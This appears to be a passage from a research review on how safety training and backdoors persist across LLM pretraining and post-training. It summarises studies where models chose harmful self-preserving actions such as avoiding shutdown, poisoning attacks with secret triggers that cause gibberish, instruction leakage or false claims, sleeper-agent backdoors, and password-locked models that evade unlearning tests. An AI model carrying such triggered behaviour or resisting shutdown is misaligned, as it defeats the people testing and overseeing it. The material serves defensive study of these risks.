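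In another experiment they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster during the unsafe training and ended lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews. The drop was also faster in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

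This is worrying for anyone hoping to fix the problem with more safety training of the same kind. But the experiment deliberately trained the model on unsafe examples, so it does not show that a model returns to its earlier behavior when later training is neutral. Ji and colleagues also did not track the effect through a complete pretraining run.

### What a model reads about AI

A model's later behavior may also depend on how AI systems are described in its pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in these descriptions. They tested the models with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering an AI assistant a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one that would, for instance, help it avoid being shut down. They had generated thousands of training documents about AI systems in situations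 similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, but none for the other 1,503.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, scenarios with related documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised the right answers. Filtering helped here, unlike in *Safety Pretraining*, where Maini and colleagues removed harmful material that a model may need to recognise a harmful request. Tice and colleagues instead removed descriptions of how AI systems behave, which a model could copy.

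All the models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The effect of the pretraining text also persisted through further training on harmless data.

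Timing mattered much less than we would expect if what a model learns in pretraining sat in a deeper layer than what it learns later. Some models saw the added text only in the final 1% of base-model training, and read about a tenth as much of it as models that saw it throughout. After post-training, they made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the others. Spreading text about badly behaved AI through pretraining left the post-trained model slightly better behaved than the ordinary one, but adding it near the end could raise the rate of harmful choices even after post-training.

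Tice and colleagues list several limits. The scenarios offer two fixed options and provide little evidence of what a model would do in a long task. The post-training data targeted misuse, such as toxic requests, so post-training designed for these scenarios might have closed more of the gap. The added text also lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

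### Implanted behaviour that survives safety training

Harmful behaviour learned in pretraining can also persist through post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who plants text on the web, hoping developers will collect it for training. They pretrained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from the attacker, and then trained the models to be helpful and harmless.

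Three of the four attacks had measurable effects after post-training. One made the model produce gibberish in up to 100% of cases when a secret trigger string appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger the model seemed normal, so routine testing would miss the problem. This attack still worked when the planted text was only 0.001% of the corpus, or about a million tokens. Another made the model repeat private instructions when the prompt contained the trigger. The third needed no trigger and changed what the model stated as fact, for example making it claim that California is larger than Texas.

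The fourth attack was meant to make the model obey harmful requests that contained the trigger, but this behaviour did not persist through post-training. The post-training data included many harmful requests with safe answers, which directly opposed it, but little or nothing that opposed the behaviours from the other three attacks. Pretrained behaviour was therefore robust to incidental forgetting, but safety training that targeted it could still suppress it.

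The best-known counterexample to the idea that behaviours learned late in training are fragile is *Sleeper Agents*, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors (hidden behaviours tied to a trigger) into models that had already finished pretraining. As Zhang and colleagues recount, later safety training on clean data did not reliably overwrite these backdoors. A comparable backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining did not survive. Hubinger and colleagues used large amounts of malicious data in a dedicated stage, whereas Zhang and colleagues scattered theirs thinly through the pretraining corpus. The amount and concentration of training seem to have mattered more here than the stage.

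The trigger may also help explain why a hidden behaviour survives safety training. Clean safety data never contains the trigger, so it may hardly activate the features behind the behaviour and leave them largely unchanged, as later training does with the specialised features in Feng and colleagues' linear network. An ordinary refusal lacks this protection because every new dataset changes how responses begin. A behaviour learned late can therefore be very durable if later training doesn't activate the features behind it.

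Research since then has concentrated on what an outsider could do. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which a small share of poisoned pretraining text produced behaviour that survived post-training. It points out that attacks on fine-tuning, including Hubinger and colleagues', need access that an ordinary person on the web does not have. It notes that the pretraining studies covered only what chatbots write, and examines whether poisoned text can make an AI agent take harmful actions after its full training.

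### The case for post-training safeguards

Late safety training can still be worthwhile, partly because it takes far less compute than pretraining. Each of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs took 32 high-end processors six to seven days, or roughly 5,000 processor-hours. Fine-tuning took four of them about four hours, or around 1/300 of the processor-hours. Although Ji and colleagues are pessimistic about post-training, they describe cleaning the pretraining data as effective but not cost-effective.

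Developers can also revise safety training that is added after pretraining. If they discover a new kind of misuse months later, or find that a model refuses too many medical questions, they can respond with a fine-tuning run within days. Tice and colleagues' final-stage models suggest a compromise, which is to add safety text to an existing base model without pretraining it again.

Whether a post-training safeguard is enough depends mostly on what other people can do with the model. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning service, outsiders cannot run the mathematics training that undid the refusals in *Safety Pretraining*. The results from before that training are then the relevant ones, and in those even the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with almost no harmful requests. The timing of safety data also did not noticeably affect Sam and colleagues'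 optimised jailbreak under ordinary sampling. The developer can do safety training last and repeat the tests after every update.

This argument covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because many companies let customers fine-tune models through a hosted service, and weights can be stolen. Prompts alone can sometimes bring back suppressed knowledge, so a private model still needs monitoring and filters on its input and output. For a model whose weights anyone can download, a safeguard gives very little protection if a day of harmless fine-tuning removes it.

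### What an unlearning evaluation should include

An evaluation meant to support a safety claim should start with knowledge of the claim's subject that the model learned in pretraining. Removing invented facts taught in a short fine-tuning run is poor evidence that a method will remove virology knowledge from pretraining. Evaluators should first confirm that the model knows the facts to be removed, and should include both frequent and rare facts because removal can affect them differently. Where evaluators need invented facts for control, they can use models such as *Hubble*'s, whose pretraining data included the inserted texts.

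The tests should then match what an attacker could do.

| Access | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Prompts only | Reworded questions, other answer formats, prompts that emphasise keywords, optimised jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuning through a hosted service | All of the above, harmless fine-tuning, the retraining test |
| The weights themselves | All of the above, changes to the model's activations, long training on text about the subject |

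Evaluators should test the effect of harmless fine-tuning even when nobody expects an attack, because ordinary customers will fine-tune the model. The fine-tuning data should include instruction data and general text with the target subject removed. Before the retraining test, evaluators should check the facts for duplicates like those in Deeb and Roger's first dataset.

Evaluators should try several learning rates and both full training and LoRA, and report the attacker's best result, because some defences against fine-tuning have held at one learning rate and failed at another. Running the same attack on an otherwise identical model, trained with the material filtered out of its data, helps distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. For large models, training this second model may be too expensive. The developer can then claim that the original model resists a certain amount of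 further training, but not that the knowledge has been removed.

Every unlearning result needs a measure of what else the model has lost, both in neighbouring subjects and in general ability. Reporting results at several strengths of unlearning is more informative than reporting one, because a method can score well on retention by removing almost nothing, or on removal by badly damaging the model. Evaluations should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that declines every question about viruses scores zero on a virology test even if it knows the answers.

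Methods designed to resist fine-tuning are harder to evaluate, because the retraining test works only if retraining can bring out whatever knowledge the weights still hold. Suppose a developer trains a model to give hazardous information only after a secret password, and also makes it very resistant to further training. The retraining test might then recover nothing, even though anyone with the password could get the information. Evaluators could check for this by building a password-locked model with the same defence and testing whether their attacks recover the knowledge they know it has.
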